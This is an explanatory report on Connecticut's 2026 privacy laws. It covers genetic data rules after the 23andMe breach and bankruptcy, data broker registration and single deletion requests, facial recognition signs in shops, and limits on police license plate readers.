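Three other states had similar bans by the time Lamont signed the act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Maryland banned the sale of all sensitive data in 2024, and Oregon and Virginia banned the sale of precise location data in 2025 and 2026. Maryland's ban, in effect since October 2025, is therefore broader than Connecticut's. Consumer Reports noted that California and Massachusetts were considering bans in 2026, and Proskauer reports that New York was too.

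### The collapse of 23andMe

Because of the exclusion for bankruptcies, whoever buys a failed company's assets can also acquire its location records. The CTDPA treats genetic data the same way. Attorney General William Tong's office concluded from the failure of 23andMe, which sold DNA tests by mail, that genetic data needed separate rules.

In October 2023, 23andMe announced a breach that affected 6.9 million customers, 65,766 of them in Connecticut. The intruders had used *credential stuffing*, trying passwords stolen from other websites. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026), the company did not require a second proof of identity at login and failed to investigate a huge spike in login attempts. It first denied the breach, then blamed its customers' passwords. Some of the data went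 on sale on the dark web. People used the data to target customers of Jewish and Chinese descent, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Submits Testimony in Support of Genetic Privacy Legislation* (2026).

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on March 23, 2025. Its Connecticut customers then had to rely mainly on the CTDPA. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Issues Consumer Alert Regarding 23andMe Bankruptcy* reminded them that they could delete their data and withdraw consent. Tong's office also intervened in the bankruptcy case.

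TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the data. As part of the sale, it agreed to tighten security, continue to honor deletion rights and comply with comprehensive privacy laws "without exception". The last promise matters in Connecticut because the CTDPA exempts nonprofits. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general settled their claims over the breach. The settlement allowed $150 million in claims, but the states could recover only $18 million from what was left of the company. Connecticut's share, which goes to the state, was $887,729, or about $13.50 for each affected resident. A separate class action settlement provides $46.75 million for customers.

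Tong's office proposed the genetic rules, and he testified for them on February 18, 2026. They began as House Bill 5128, and in April the Senate added substantially similar provisions to the privacy bill.

### Consents, bans and deletion

The rules cover any business in the state that offers genetic tests directly to consumers, or that collects, uses or analyzes genetic data that consumers provide. They therefore apply to a genealogy website that only lets people upload DNA files from elsewhere, but not to a doctor who orders a test for a medical purpose. Nonprofits are not exempt, so TTAM, which now calls itself 23andMe Research Institute, would have to comply even without its promise.

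| What the company wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Accept a sample, genetic data or payment | To disclose its policies first |
| Test the sample and report the results | Express consent, after naming everyone who may see the results |
| Keep the sample after the test | Separate express consent |
| Use the data for anything beyond the test's primary purpose | Separate express consent |
| Transfer the data to anyone except a vendor or service provider | Separate express consent |
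| Do research for publication, or give data to outside researchers | Informed consent under federal rules for human research subjects, on top of any other consent the use needs |
| Give test results to police | The customer's express consent, or a court order, warrant or subpoena |
| Give genetic data to the customer's employer, to a health, life or long-term care insurer, or to a third party for marketing | Not allowed |

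*Express consent* means an affirmative response to a clear and prominent notice about a specific purpose. A customer can therefore agree to an ancestry test but refuse to let the company store the leftover saliva or to take part in drug research.

The last row has no exception for consent, and it also covers firms that supply insurers with data for assessing risk. These bans apply only to the testing company, so they do not stop a life insurer from asking an applicant about a DNA test, or the applicant from handing over the results. An insurer that sells only disability coverage is not on the list, so a testing company could still send it data with the customer's consent. A company may also use genetic data for its own marketing if the customer separately agrees.

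Customers can see their genetic data and have the company delete it. They can also have the company destroy their sample and confirm the destruction. They can withdraw consent to research, including research by outside organizations that already have the data. The genetic provisions list no exceptions to deletion and set no deadline. They also leave open whether consent given before October 1 is enough for a sample already in storage.

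The rules do not cover de-identified data, which must not be reasonably linkable to an identifiable individual. Statistics about thousands of customers can qualify, but a single person's full DNA sequence may never qualify. Tong called DNA "inherently identifiable" in his testimony.

If these genetic data rules had been in force in 2025, 23andMe would have needed separate consent from each covered customer before transferring that customer's data to TTAM. Unlike the CTDPA, the rules have no exclusion for bankruptcies. A future buyer might try to avoid the consent requirement by acquiring the company itself, so that the data never leave it. How a federal bankruptcy court would treat such a deal is uncertain.

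### What a property right might add

Section 18 gives consumers a "property right" in their samples and test results, and exclusive control over how a testing company collects, uses, keeps, discloses or destroys them. The right belongs to the person who takes the test, so a brother who shares much of the same DNA but never took a test has no say in what the company does with it.

Section 19 requires companies to respect this right, so the Attorney General can use it against conduct that the more specific rules miss. For example, Canter's *Connecticut Enacts Genetic Privacy Law* describes a right to revoke consent for the use and storage of genetic data, but the specific provision in the enacted text covers only research. A customer who wants to keep an account but stop some other use of the results would have to rely on section 18.

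Whether customers can sue is less clear. Section 19 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and creates no private right of action, but both provisions apply only to that section. Section 18 has no enforcement clause. A customer whose sample a company misused might therefore sue for *conversion*, the long-established claim against someone who wrongfully takes or uses another person's property. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim from a patient whose doctor had used his cells to develop a valuable cell line, partly because it doubted that he still owned them. Section 18 would resolve that doubt about ownership in Connecticut.

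A company would reply that the legislature wrote the genetic provisions as one scheme and gave enforcement to the Attorney General alone. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) supports that reading, since it describes violations of the genetic provisions in general as matters for the Attorney General and not for private suits. The act's wording gives customers a slightly better argument. Even a customer who won might recover very little, because one saliva sample has almost no market value.

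The property right could matter more if another testing company fails. Bankruptcy courts generally look to state law to decide what a debtor owns, and a bankrupt company can't sell property that belongs to its customers. Customers would have a stronger argument against the sale of stored samples than of test results, because the company produced the results and could claim an interest in its own copy.

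Texas has a similar property right, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Covington's *Utah and South Dakota Enact Genetic Privacy Laws* (2026) covers the laws those two states passed in 2026. It also covers a West Virginia bill that would expressly let individuals sue, whereas Connecticut left open whether they can.

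## Data broker registration and deletion by a single request

The CTDPA lets residents ask a company to delete their personal data, but they first have to know that the company has it. Residents often don't know that a data broker has their data, because many brokers have never dealt with the people in their files. Sections 1 to 10 of the 2026 privacy act require brokers to identify themselves in a public registry. From 2028, these sections also let a resident send one deletion request to all of them.

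The legislature rewrote much of this system before it took effect. Governor Lamont signed two clean-up bills a week after the main act, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law* (2026). One, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), changed how the state verifies requests, what brokers must do about data held by their vendors, and how fines add up. Some guides, including a comparison with California by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, still describe the original text on these points.

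### Who counts as a data broker

A *data broker* is any business, or any part of one, that sells or licenses brokered personal data to someone else. *Brokered personal data* means any of the following details about a Connecticut resident, once a business has categorized or organized them for sale or license:

- name, address, or date or place of birth
- mother's maiden name
- biometric data used to identify the person, such as a fingerprint
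- the name or address of someone in the person's immediate family or household
- a Social Security number or other government identification number
- anything else that would let a reasonable person identify the resident with reasonable certainty.

One item of data about each person is enough, so a list of the names of recent boat buyers qualifies. Licensing includes giving paying customers access to a searchable database, even if no copy of the data leaves the broker's servers. The definition of a data broker has no minimum business size. Fox Rothschild's *Connecticut's New Data Broker Law (SB 4)* (2026) points out that the definition covers individuals, so a freelancer who regularly sells lists of sales leads may have to register.

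The enacted definition of a data broker is not limited to companies primarily engaged in data brokerage, although CBIA told its members that the final bill applied only to such companies. A software company with a small division that sells lists of homeowners is a broker with respect to that division. Simply running a loyalty program or keeping customer records is not data brokerage, as Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) notes.

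### Registration

From January 1, 2027, a broker may not sell or license brokered personal data in Connecticut unless it has registered with the state's Department of Consumer Protection. Registration costs $2,500 a year, up from $600 in the committee version that the Connecticut General Assembly published in April. The broker must disclose:

- its name, mailing address, website, and a phone number and email address that it actively monitors
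- a web page, free of dark patterns, that explains how to use each CTDPA right
- whether it collects data on minors, precise location data, or reproductive or sexual health data
- how it will avoid selling data illegally
- how far certain federal privacy laws and a state insurance law regulate it or its subsidiaries
- in later years, its latest figures on deletion requests and whether it has had an audit
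- anything else the department asks for.

The department will publish the answers, so residents will be able to see, for instance, which brokers collect precise location data, even though brokers covered by the CTDPA can no longer sell that data.

An initial registration expires on December 31 of the year in which the department issues it, so a broker that registers in December 2026 would have to renew almost immediately, and pay another $2,500, to keep selling on January 1, 2027. The department could avoid this by dating the first registrations January 1.

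The most recent state guidance appears to be the Connecticut Attorney General's September 16 notice, which doesn't explain how to apply. The department may write regulations and take registrations through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which state regulators use for mortgage lenders and other financial firms. New Jersey's experience suggests that the date could be pushed back. Its data broker law took effect in June 2026, but regulators postponed registration and fees until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

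### How one request works

Suppose Luis, who lives in New Haven, keeps getting calls from scammers who know his mother's maiden name. The state must open its deletion system by July 1, 2028, and he submits a request on July 10 at no charge. He can exclude particular brokers, so he leaves out a genealogy company whose family records he wants to keep online.

The state starts verifying requests on August 15, 2028. The original act relied on driver's license numbers, which would have shut out residents who don't drive. Luis can now send any information sufficient to show that he lives in Connecticut. If he sends a license number, the state may use it only for verification, but the clean-up act removed an outright ban on storing or sharing it. Proof of residence is weaker evidence of identity than a license, so the department will need a way to stop people from sending requests in other people's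 names.

Starting October 1, 2028, registered brokers must check the system at least once every 45 days. If the first 45-day period starts that day, a broker might not see Luis's request until November 15, more than four months after he sent it.

To find Luis in its files, the broker needs a detail such as his email address. The act does not specify how to match it. California's regulations use *hashing*, in which the state and the broker each convert the detail into a code and compare the codes instead of exchanging the detail. Hashing is safer than sending readable addresses, but a misspelled address produces a different code and no match.

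Once the broker finds Luis, it must delete the personal data it maintains about him, unless an exception applies. It must keep whatever data it needs to continue complying, perhaps his email address, and may not use that data for anything else. The clean-up act added this rule because a broker that had erased all its data about Luis would not recognize him when it next bought a file with his name in it. The broker must repeat the process at least every 45 days, and it may not keep, use or disclose new data about him.

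The original act would also have required the broker to tell its vendors to delete Luis's data. The clean-up act dropped that duty, though a broker probably still "maintains" data that it stores on a vendor's servers. The request does not apply to copies of the data that the broker has already sold. A telemarketer that bought Luis's phone number in June has no duty under this system to delete it, unless the telemarketer is also a registered broker.

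If the state cannot verify the request, brokers may keep the data, but they must treat the request as an opt-out under the CTDPA. For this opt-out, the act cites the paragraph on sales of personal data, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) gives targeted advertising as its example. Luis would get most of what he wanted if the sales stopped, but the broker would still have his file and could lose it in a breach.

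### What brokers may keep

The act lists 15 purposes for which a broker may keep, use or disclose data despite a verified request. Each applies only as far as "reasonably necessary", and a broker that keeps data for one of them may not use the data for anything else.

The exception for preventing fraud and other illegal activity is probably the most important commercially. A broker that helps banks confirm their customers' identities could keep Luis's name, birth date and Social Security number and continue to disclose them for that purpose, but it could not sell them to an advertiser. Luis might want this exception, since deleting his record could make it harder for a bank to spot someone impersonating him.

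The exception for internal research is harder to justify. Like the similar exception in the CTDPA, it could cover training an AI model, in this case on the files of people who asked for deletion. A broker with ten million files would struggle to show that it needs Luis's in particular, so the exception will be narrow if the department requires that showing. If the department requires only that the research need files of this kind, a broker could keep nearly everything for research.

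After a deletion request, brokers may still keep data to comply with a law or subpoena, defend a legal claim, or cooperate with police about suspected illegal conduct. Other exceptions cover product recalls, contracts with the resident, emergencies and independently reviewed scientific research.

### Businesses and data outside the system

Companies need not register for credit reporting activities that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. A credit bureau can sell credit reports to lenders without registering, but the exemption does not cover a separate business in marketing lists. Financial firms have the same kind of exemption for activities regulated by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on banks' handling of customer data. That law also restricts what credit bureaus may do with names, addresses and Social Security numbers they receive from banks, so much of the data used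 to identify people may stay outside Connecticut's system.

The exemption for businesses with a direct relationship to the consumer is much less clear. It covers a business that collects information about someone who "is or was" its contractual partner, investor or donor, or who had a similar relationship with it. A shop could therefore sell a list of its customers without registering, even if they last bought something ten years ago. A free app could argue that everyone who accepted its terms has a contract with it.

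Read literally, the exemption covers the whole business, not only its data about customers. A people-search site has contracts with its subscribers, so it could claim to be exempt even for its files on people who are not subscribers. That reading would leave very few brokers to register, and a court should probably apply the exemption person by person. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the provision less defined than similar ones in Oregon and Vermont, and the law unusually broad because it does not clearly exclude direct relationships. Fox Rothschild describes the law as more tailored than California's, with broader exemptions. Much of the difference between these assessments depends on how the department reads this provision.

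Hospitals, health insurers and others covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt, as are political committees. The clean-up act added an exemption for motor vehicle records that companies handle in compliance with federal law. A business also does not have to register if it sells only certain other things, such as access to newspapers, directory assistance, or information from government records that it has not compiled into online profiles or used to draw inferences about people.

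People-search sites compile online profiles, so they generally have to register, but the single request may not cover everything they publish. Brokers must delete "personal data", as the CTDPA defines it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this term is broader than brokered personal data, so a broker may have to delete a person's shopping history as well as the name and address that made it a broker. But the definition excludes publicly available information, so a profile made entirely from land and court records seems to fall outside the single request, even though the CTDPA's own right to deletion now covers it.

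A resident could reply that the registration rules treat some public information as brokered personal data, so the legislature must have meant brokers to delete it. The department could settle the question by regulation. The question affects many people. Singer, Hutnik and deLorimier (2026) report in *Connecticut's Privacy Report Highlights Rising Expectations for Businesses* that nearly a third of the privacy complaints the Attorney General received in a year involved potentially exempt companies or data, including people-search sites and brokers that relied on the exclusion for public information.

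### Reports, audits and fines

By July 1, 2029, and every year after, each business that was a registered broker in the previous calendar year must publish how many requests it accessed and how many led it to delete data, keep data, or do some of each. The first figures will be limited because brokers do not have to process requests before October 2028. A broker that keeps data must report how often it relied on an exception and how often on an exemption, but it does not have to say which one, so the public will not be able to tell whether it kept the data for fraud prevention or product research.

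By July 1, 2031, and every three years after that, each broker must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance with the deletion rules. The first audits could come almost three years after deletions begin. The broker must keep each report for at least six years but has to give it to the department only on request, within five business days.

The department can fine a broker up to $200 per day per consumer for each violation, after notice and a hearing. One violation involving one resident could cost $73,000 over a year, about 29 times the registration fee. Before the clean-up act added "per consumer", a broker that ignored a thousand people's requests could have argued that it had committed a single violation. Such a broker now faces up to $73 million a year in fines. CBIA had credited the final bill with "less punitive penalties" for inadvertent lapses, but the added words make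 that description hard to defend. They are also hard to apply to some violations, such as a late annual report, which doesn't concern any particular consumer.

The fines also apply under Section 3, which forbids data brokers to sell personal data in violation of the CTDPA. A broker that sold the precise locations of 10,000 residents on a single day could therefore owe the department up to $2 million, in addition to any action by the Attorney General. The prohibition took effect on October 1, 2026, and does not depend on the registration deadline.

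Registration fees and fines go into an account that the department can spend only on the deletion system. If 500 brokers registered, their fees would bring in $1.25 million a year. The department may also charge brokers for access to the system, up to the cost of providing it.

### How California's system compares

The Future of Privacy Forum counts Connecticut as the second state to combine a data broker registry with a single deletion request, after California, which passed its Delete Act in 2023. California opened its deletion system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to residents in January 2026.

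| | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a broker | A business that sells or licenses listed kinds of data | A business that knowingly collects and sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship |
| Yearly fee | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| Registration deadline | Before selling, from January 1, 2027 | January 31 each year |
| Residents can send requests | By July 1, 2028 | Since January 1, 2026 |
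| Brokers must process requests | From October 1, 2028 | Since August 1, 2026 |
| How often brokers check | At least every 45 days | At least every 45 days |
| First audits | By July 1, 2031 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Fine for ignoring a request | Up to $200 a day per consumer | $200 a day per request |

PYMNTS, a business news site, highlighted the two definitions in its account of Davis+Gilbert's comparison. A company that sells its own customers' names clearly falls outside California's definition, but in Connecticut it has to rely on the vague exemption for direct relationships. California also asks brokers whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI, foreign actors, law enforcement or the federal government. Connecticut's act does not list these questions, but the department can add them to its application form.

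In January 2026, California's privacy agency announced a $62,600 fine against S&P Global, the financial data company, which had gone 313 days without registering. California fines brokers by the day, regardless of how many consumers' data they hold. At Connecticut's maximum rate, the same lapse could cost $62,600 for each resident whose data was involved, or $62.6 million for a thousand residents.

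Connecticut's deletion duties bind only registered brokers, so an unregistered broker doesn't have to check for deletion requests. It can be fined for selling without registration, but only if the department finds it. In June 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, written with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, combined five state registries into a list of more than 750 brokers and found hundreds missing from some of them. Some of those brokers may not have had to register in every state, since the states' definitions differ. Connecticut could start looking for unregistered brokers by comparing its registry with the others. The act also lets the department hire an outside body to run a multistate deletion system, so the department might not have to build everything itself.

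### The safety argument and the objections

Supporters said the system would protect people's physical safety as well as their privacy. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said the law would make it harder to stalk people, steal their identities or target them with scams. The murder of Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, at her home in June 2025 illustrates the risk. The FBI said the man charged with killing her had a list of websites for finding people's home addresses.

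Such searches would be harder if fewer copies of an address existed, but Connecticut's system will not help before 2028. Even then, it may not remove an address that comes only from public records.

CBIA raised concerns about security, liability and feasibility. The security concern is reasonable, because a central system will hold identifying details of people who especially want privacy. The act requires technical and physical safeguards and exempts deletion requests from public records law. CBIA also argued that registration, reporting and audits could discourage investment in Connecticut. The costs of complying will burden small brokers most, because they pay the same fee as the largest and need the same kind of audit.

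In September 2026, Spokeo and several other people-search companies sued the Attorney General in federal court, claiming that the CTDPA's new right to delete online profiles is unconstitutional. According to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*, they argue that the law singles out companies that publish public material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech. If they win on that ground, the department will have trouble using the single deletion request to remove the same profiles.

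## Facial recognition in shops and license plate readers on roads

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut shops that scan customers' faces to catch thieves have had to post signs at their doors. Limits on cameras that read license plates took effect the same day and apply to police and other public agencies. The facial recognition rule is in the 2026 privacy act, and the license plate limits are in Public Act 26-14.

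### From a ban to a sign

On January 7, 2026, Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff and Senator James Maroney announced that they would try to ban facial recognition in retail stores. In the announcement, Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) pointed to notices that the supermarket chain Wegmans had posted in several of its New York stores.

Connecticut shops were using the technology too. CT Insider reporters visited eight ShopRite supermarkets in the state and saw notices about facial recognition at seven, and staff confirmed its use at the eighth, according to ID Tech Wire's *ShopRite Facial Recognition Use Draws Scrutiny as Connecticut Considers Retail Restrictions* (2026). According to the notices, ShopRite analyzed the geometry of faces for security and might keep data for up to 90 days on people who matched no one. Thompson (2026) reported in *State senators to introduce bill banning facial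 recognition technology* that Stop & Shop and Stew Leonard's said they did not use facial recognition.

Duff told WSHU (2026) in February that a sign was not enough, because shoppers would have no real choice if every grocery store scanned faces. By late April, legislators had decided to regulate the technology instead of banning it, according to CT Mirror, and the rule they passed relies heavily on signs.

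### What a shop must do

Faceprints are sensitive data, so a company normally needs consent to process them. But the CTDPA has long had an exception for preventing or investigating security incidents, fraud and other illegal activity. A shop could therefore scan every customer to look for known shoplifters without their consent.

Section 16 of the 2026 privacy act kept this exception and attached conditions to it. Before the section took effect, Public Act 26-100 replaced it with a very similar version, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. A business that relies on the exception to use facial recognition on its premises must now:

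- match faces only against a database that it alone maintains
- post a clearly legible sign at each entrance, except entrances to employee-only areas
- include on the sign a conspicuous link or QR code that leads to its facial recognition policy
- give the Attorney General's contact information in that policy.

The policy may also explain how the shop's loss prevention officers deal with customers, but it doesn't have to.

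The law defines facial recognition as technology that analyzes facial features "to uniquely and personally identify a specific individual", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This definition therefore excludes a camera that only counts faces at the door. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, had complained that an earlier definition would have included such cameras.

The replacement version also lets a business skip these conditions for a customer who has consented to facial recognition "in the course of a commercial transaction". A customer who signs up to pay with their face at checkout could give that consent. A camera at the door, however, scans people before they have bought or agreed to anything.

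The database condition favors large chains. Wegmans is one company, so it can use a single watchlist in all its stores. Members of the ShopRite cooperative own their stores separately, so they would probably break the rule if they pooled their watchlists. A shop can probably pay a vendor to store its database if the vendor acts only on the shop's instructions, but the text doesn't address this.

The condition also has a gap, because it restricts who maintains the database but not where the pictures come from. Shops could apparently email each other photographs of a suspected thief and add them to their own lists. That would be slower than a shared system, but it could put the same person on many lists.

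Police can also obtain the data. Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) mentioned fears that shops might sell or share face data with federal immigration agencies. A shop would need the customer's consent to sell a faceprint, but the CTDPA's general exceptions let it answer a federal subpoena or help police with a suspected crime without that consent.

A shop that has not yet put up its facial recognition signs is probably already breaking the law. The Future of Privacy Forum gives October 1, 2026, as the start date for the facial recognition rules. Recording Law's *Connecticut Requires Facial-Recognition Signs (PA 26-64)* (2026) repeated reports that the Attorney General would begin enforcing the sign requirement on February 1, 2027. That date seems to come from the rules on personalized prices, which another bill, House Bill 5563, moved to February. Inside Privacy also connects the February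 date to pricing.

### A shopper on the wrong list

Suppose Maya stops at a supermarket that uses facial recognition. She sees the sign and can scan the code to read the policy, or she can shop elsewhere. Walking past the sign doesn't count as consent, but the store doesn't need her consent to use facial recognition.

A camera photographs the shopper as she enters. Software converts her face into a *template*, a list of numbers that represents its features, and compares it with the templates of people on the store's watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software sends an alert only if a score reaches a threshold that the store or its vendor has chosen.

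If Maya matches no one, the store may still keep her template for a while, because the new conditions set no time limit. But the CTDPA requires a business that uses one of its exceptions to process only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and to prove that it has done so. A store could easily justify keeping a convicted shoplifter's template, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping everyone else's for 90 days.

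On this visit, the software wrongly matches Maya to a woman the store caught stealing last year and alerts a guard. The rule doesn't require him to compare the two faces himself. He orders Maya to leave and, believing she is the thief, adds her picture to the watchlist. From then on, even perfectly accurate software will send an alert whenever she comes in.

The bill that the General Law Committee approved in March would have helped her, because it required a store's policy to give shoppers a way to find out whether they were in the store's database and to request removal (Connecticut General Assembly, *Joint Favorable Report*, 2026). Some reports on the Senate debate in April still mentioned a right to removal, but the enacted section does not contain one.

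Maya can still use the CTDPA's general right to delete personal data. The store may refuse if it reasonably needs her picture to prevent theft, but that argument is weak if she has never stolen anything. She first has to persuade the store that she hasn't, and if it ignores her, she can only complain to the Attorney General. If the guard had detained her without reasonable grounds, she might also have been able to sue for false imprisonment, as she could before October.

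Tim Phelan, president of the Connecticut Retail Network, had asked the committee to let shops refuse deletion requests for data they use for safety or to prevent theft. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that criminals could use deletion requests to avoid detection. It also said that retailers sometimes use outside tools to follow theft rings from one shop to another, which the exclusive-database condition now makes harder.

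These concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify removing the whole procedure. The enacted rule requires no review in either case, but it could have let a shop reject a request from someone it had recorded stealing while still requiring it to review a disputed match.

Consumer Reports supported the facial recognition section as first drafted, according to testimony by its analyst Matt Schwartz (2026). The ACLU of Connecticut called the privacy bill a meaningful step but wanted stronger protections. Business groups still found the later version demanding, and CBIA's *Senate Advances Far-Reaching Data Privacy Bill* notes the extra documentation and compliance work for retailers. That work should be modest for a shop with one entrance and a short policy.

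### How often the software is wrong

The rule sets no accuracy standard and doesn't require shops to test their systems. Recent evidence suggests that good software makes few mistakes per scan, but that a substantial share of alerts can still be wrong because shops scan so many people.

A trial in New Zealand shows how this happens. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, used facial recognition in 25 stores for several months in 2024, and the country's Privacy Commissioner reported on the trial in June 2025. The cameras made about 226 million face scans, counting repeat scans of the same people. They produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. About three in ten alerts were unconfirmed, even though there was only about one unconfirmed alert for every 420,000 scans. Very few shoppers are on a watchlist, so even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces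 a noticeable number of false alarms.

The trial also had safeguards that Connecticut doesn't require. Two trained employees had to check each match. Stores listed only people linked to seriously harmful behavior, could not add anyone under 18, and did not share their lists. During the trial, the company raised the similarity needed for an alert from 90 to 92.5 percent. An evaluation estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behavior in the stores by 16 percent. A Connecticut shop that used the same software with a lower threshold and had one busy guard checking matches could get much worse results.

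Errors may also be much more common for some groups. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of software that police used to search a national database of photographs. The laboratory measured how often the software returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At a low match threshold, this happened in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men.

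These were police searches rather than scans at a shop door, and the British government said that a newer system it had bought showed no statistically significant bias. Although the results don't prove that a Connecticut supermarket's software is biased, they show why a shop needs to know how its own product performs at the threshold it has chosen, which the new rule does not require.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, many of them from blurry pictures, and that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores. In another incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because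 of a false match. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

Software has improved since then, but several of Rite Aid's alleged failures would not violate Connecticut's new conditions. A shop could post the right signs and keep its own database, yet fill it with blurry pictures and never test the results. The Attorney General would have to rely on other laws, such as the CTDPA's ban on processing data in a way that breaks anti-discrimination laws.

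### The law that limits plate readers

An *automated license plate reader* photographs passing vehicles and records each plate number as searchable text, with the time and place. One reading reveals little, but readings from many cameras over several weeks can show where someone works, worships or sees a doctor.

The Senate removed limits on these cameras from the 2026 privacy bill before passing it, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 4* (2026). However, StateScoop and Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules* both reported that the act included those limits.

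The limits are in sections 13 to 15 of Public Act 26-14, formerly Senate Bill 397, which Governor Lamont signed on May 4, 2026. The act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Democracy and Government Accountability* (2026), is mostly about police, federal officers and immigration enforcement. Legislators added a separate plate reader bill to it during the session, according to the ACLU of Connecticut's *S.B. 397* (2026).

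### Flock and immigration enforcement

These limits arose from a dispute over Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that supplies cameras to police departments across Connecticut. A CT Insider investigation, as described by Police1, found that some of these departments were sharing data with a national network. Agencies in other states had searched the data thousands of times and gave reasons such as "ICE" (the federal immigration enforcement agency) or "immigration". Connecticut already had a law, the Trust Act, that restricts what local police may tell immigration agencies.

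Duff told the General Law Committee that police in other states had accessed Connecticut data "hundreds of thousands of times", a figure that covers searches for any reason. He also mentioned a Texas search of Illinois data for a woman who had allegedly sought an abortion.

Flock's director of government affairs, Kevin Kane, answered that police departments own their data and decide who can see it. He said that Flock had never sold customers' data, that federal agencies were not part of any broad sharing network, and that the company had built filters to block searches related to immigration enforcement or reproductive care.

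Kane's statements and CT Insider's findings can both be true. A Connecticut department could own its data and choose to join the national network, and a sheriff in another state could then search that data for immigration officers who had no access themselves. The filters should stop some of these searches, but if they depend on the reason an officer enters, the officer can get around them by typing "investigation".

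### What police may do with plate data

Since October 1, Connecticut police may use plate readers to look for vehicles on official lists, such as lists of stolen cars or missing people. They may also search stored data to find a missing or endangered person, a stolen vehicle, or someone with an outstanding warrant.

Officers may also search the data for a specific criminal investigation if there is reasonable suspicion that someone has committed the offense. They must record the reason and any case number. They don't need a warrant or any reason to suspect the driver they are looking up.

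Other public agencies may use the cameras for tasks such as enforcing parking rules, studying traffic and securing state buildings. The law does not cover speed cameras, red-light cameras or school bus cameras.

Public agencies may not use the data to help enforce immigration law, to identify people taking part in protests or other activity protected by the First Amendment, or to investigate people over reproductive or gender-affirming care that is legal in Connecticut. They also may not monitor people because of traits such as race, nationality, income or disability.

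Agencies must generally delete plate reader data within 21 days. Police can keep it longer as evidence in an active case if a supervisor approves, or under a warrant or court order. The original bill set the limit at seven days, and a witness quoted in a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) committee report objected that this could hinder investigations.

Another exception lets an agency keep data past 21 days if the data "may be necessary" to show that a possible future offense is a repeat offense with a higher penalty. This makes sense for a driver who has just received a parking ticket, since the next fine might be larger. But the exception has no time limit, and an agency could try to apply it to vehicles whose drivers have done nothing wrong yet. A court should probably require at least a first offense.

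The rules on sharing depend on who is asking.

| Who wants the data | What they need |
|---|---|
| Another Connecticut public agency | A documented request about a specific case, for any real-time, bulk or automatic access |
| Police in Massachusetts, New York or Rhode Island | A written promise to follow Connecticut's restrictions |
| A task force that includes a Connecticut agency | The same promise, approval from the head of the task force, and a specific investigation |
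| Any other police force, including federal agencies | A judge's warrant based on probable cause, or a possible match in the federal terrorist database |
| The vehicle's registered owner | Agreement from any other owners |

A Connecticut department can stay in a national network only if every participant signs a declaration that it will follow these rules. This should end the kind of open access that CT Insider found. The weakness is that a Connecticut department cannot easily check what police in a neighboring state, such as New York, do with the data after signing. If a department suspects misuse, it must notify the state's Police Officer Standards and Training Council. The council can then order every Connecticut department to stop sharing with the agency responsible.

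### Vendors, lawsuits and public records

Any contract that a public agency has signed or renewed with a plate reader company since May 4 must prohibit the company from selling the data, and from sharing it without the agency's written permission for a specific purpose. The company may not give anyone else access unless a warrant or court order requires it, and a subpoena is not enough.

The original act also prohibited vendors from storing different agencies' data together. A company that serves many towns from one system would have had difficulty complying. Public Act 26-76 later removed the prohibition, according to Chen (2026) in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*.

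The Attorney General can sue a vendor for any of the prohibited conduct and seek damages and up to $2,500 per violation. This power doesn't seem to depend on the contract's wording, so it probably also covers vendors with older contracts. Since October 1, individuals have also been able to sue an agency or its vendor for a court order or a declaration that the law was broken, but not for money.

People have to learn that someone misused their data before they can sue. The law makes the plate readings confidential, which police chiefs wanted because stalkers might otherwise request them. The state's Freedom of Information Commission had warned that earlier investigations into misuse depended on public records. The final text keeps search logs and audits public once agencies remove the plate data, so journalists can still find out how often police searched and why. Camera locations are also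 public, except for cameras bought with federal homeland security money on condition that their locations stay secret.

The training council had until December 1, 2026, to adopt a model policy, and police departments must adopt that policy or a stricter one by January 1, 2027. By January 31 each year, departments that used plate readers in the previous year must publish figures on scans, searches and sharing.

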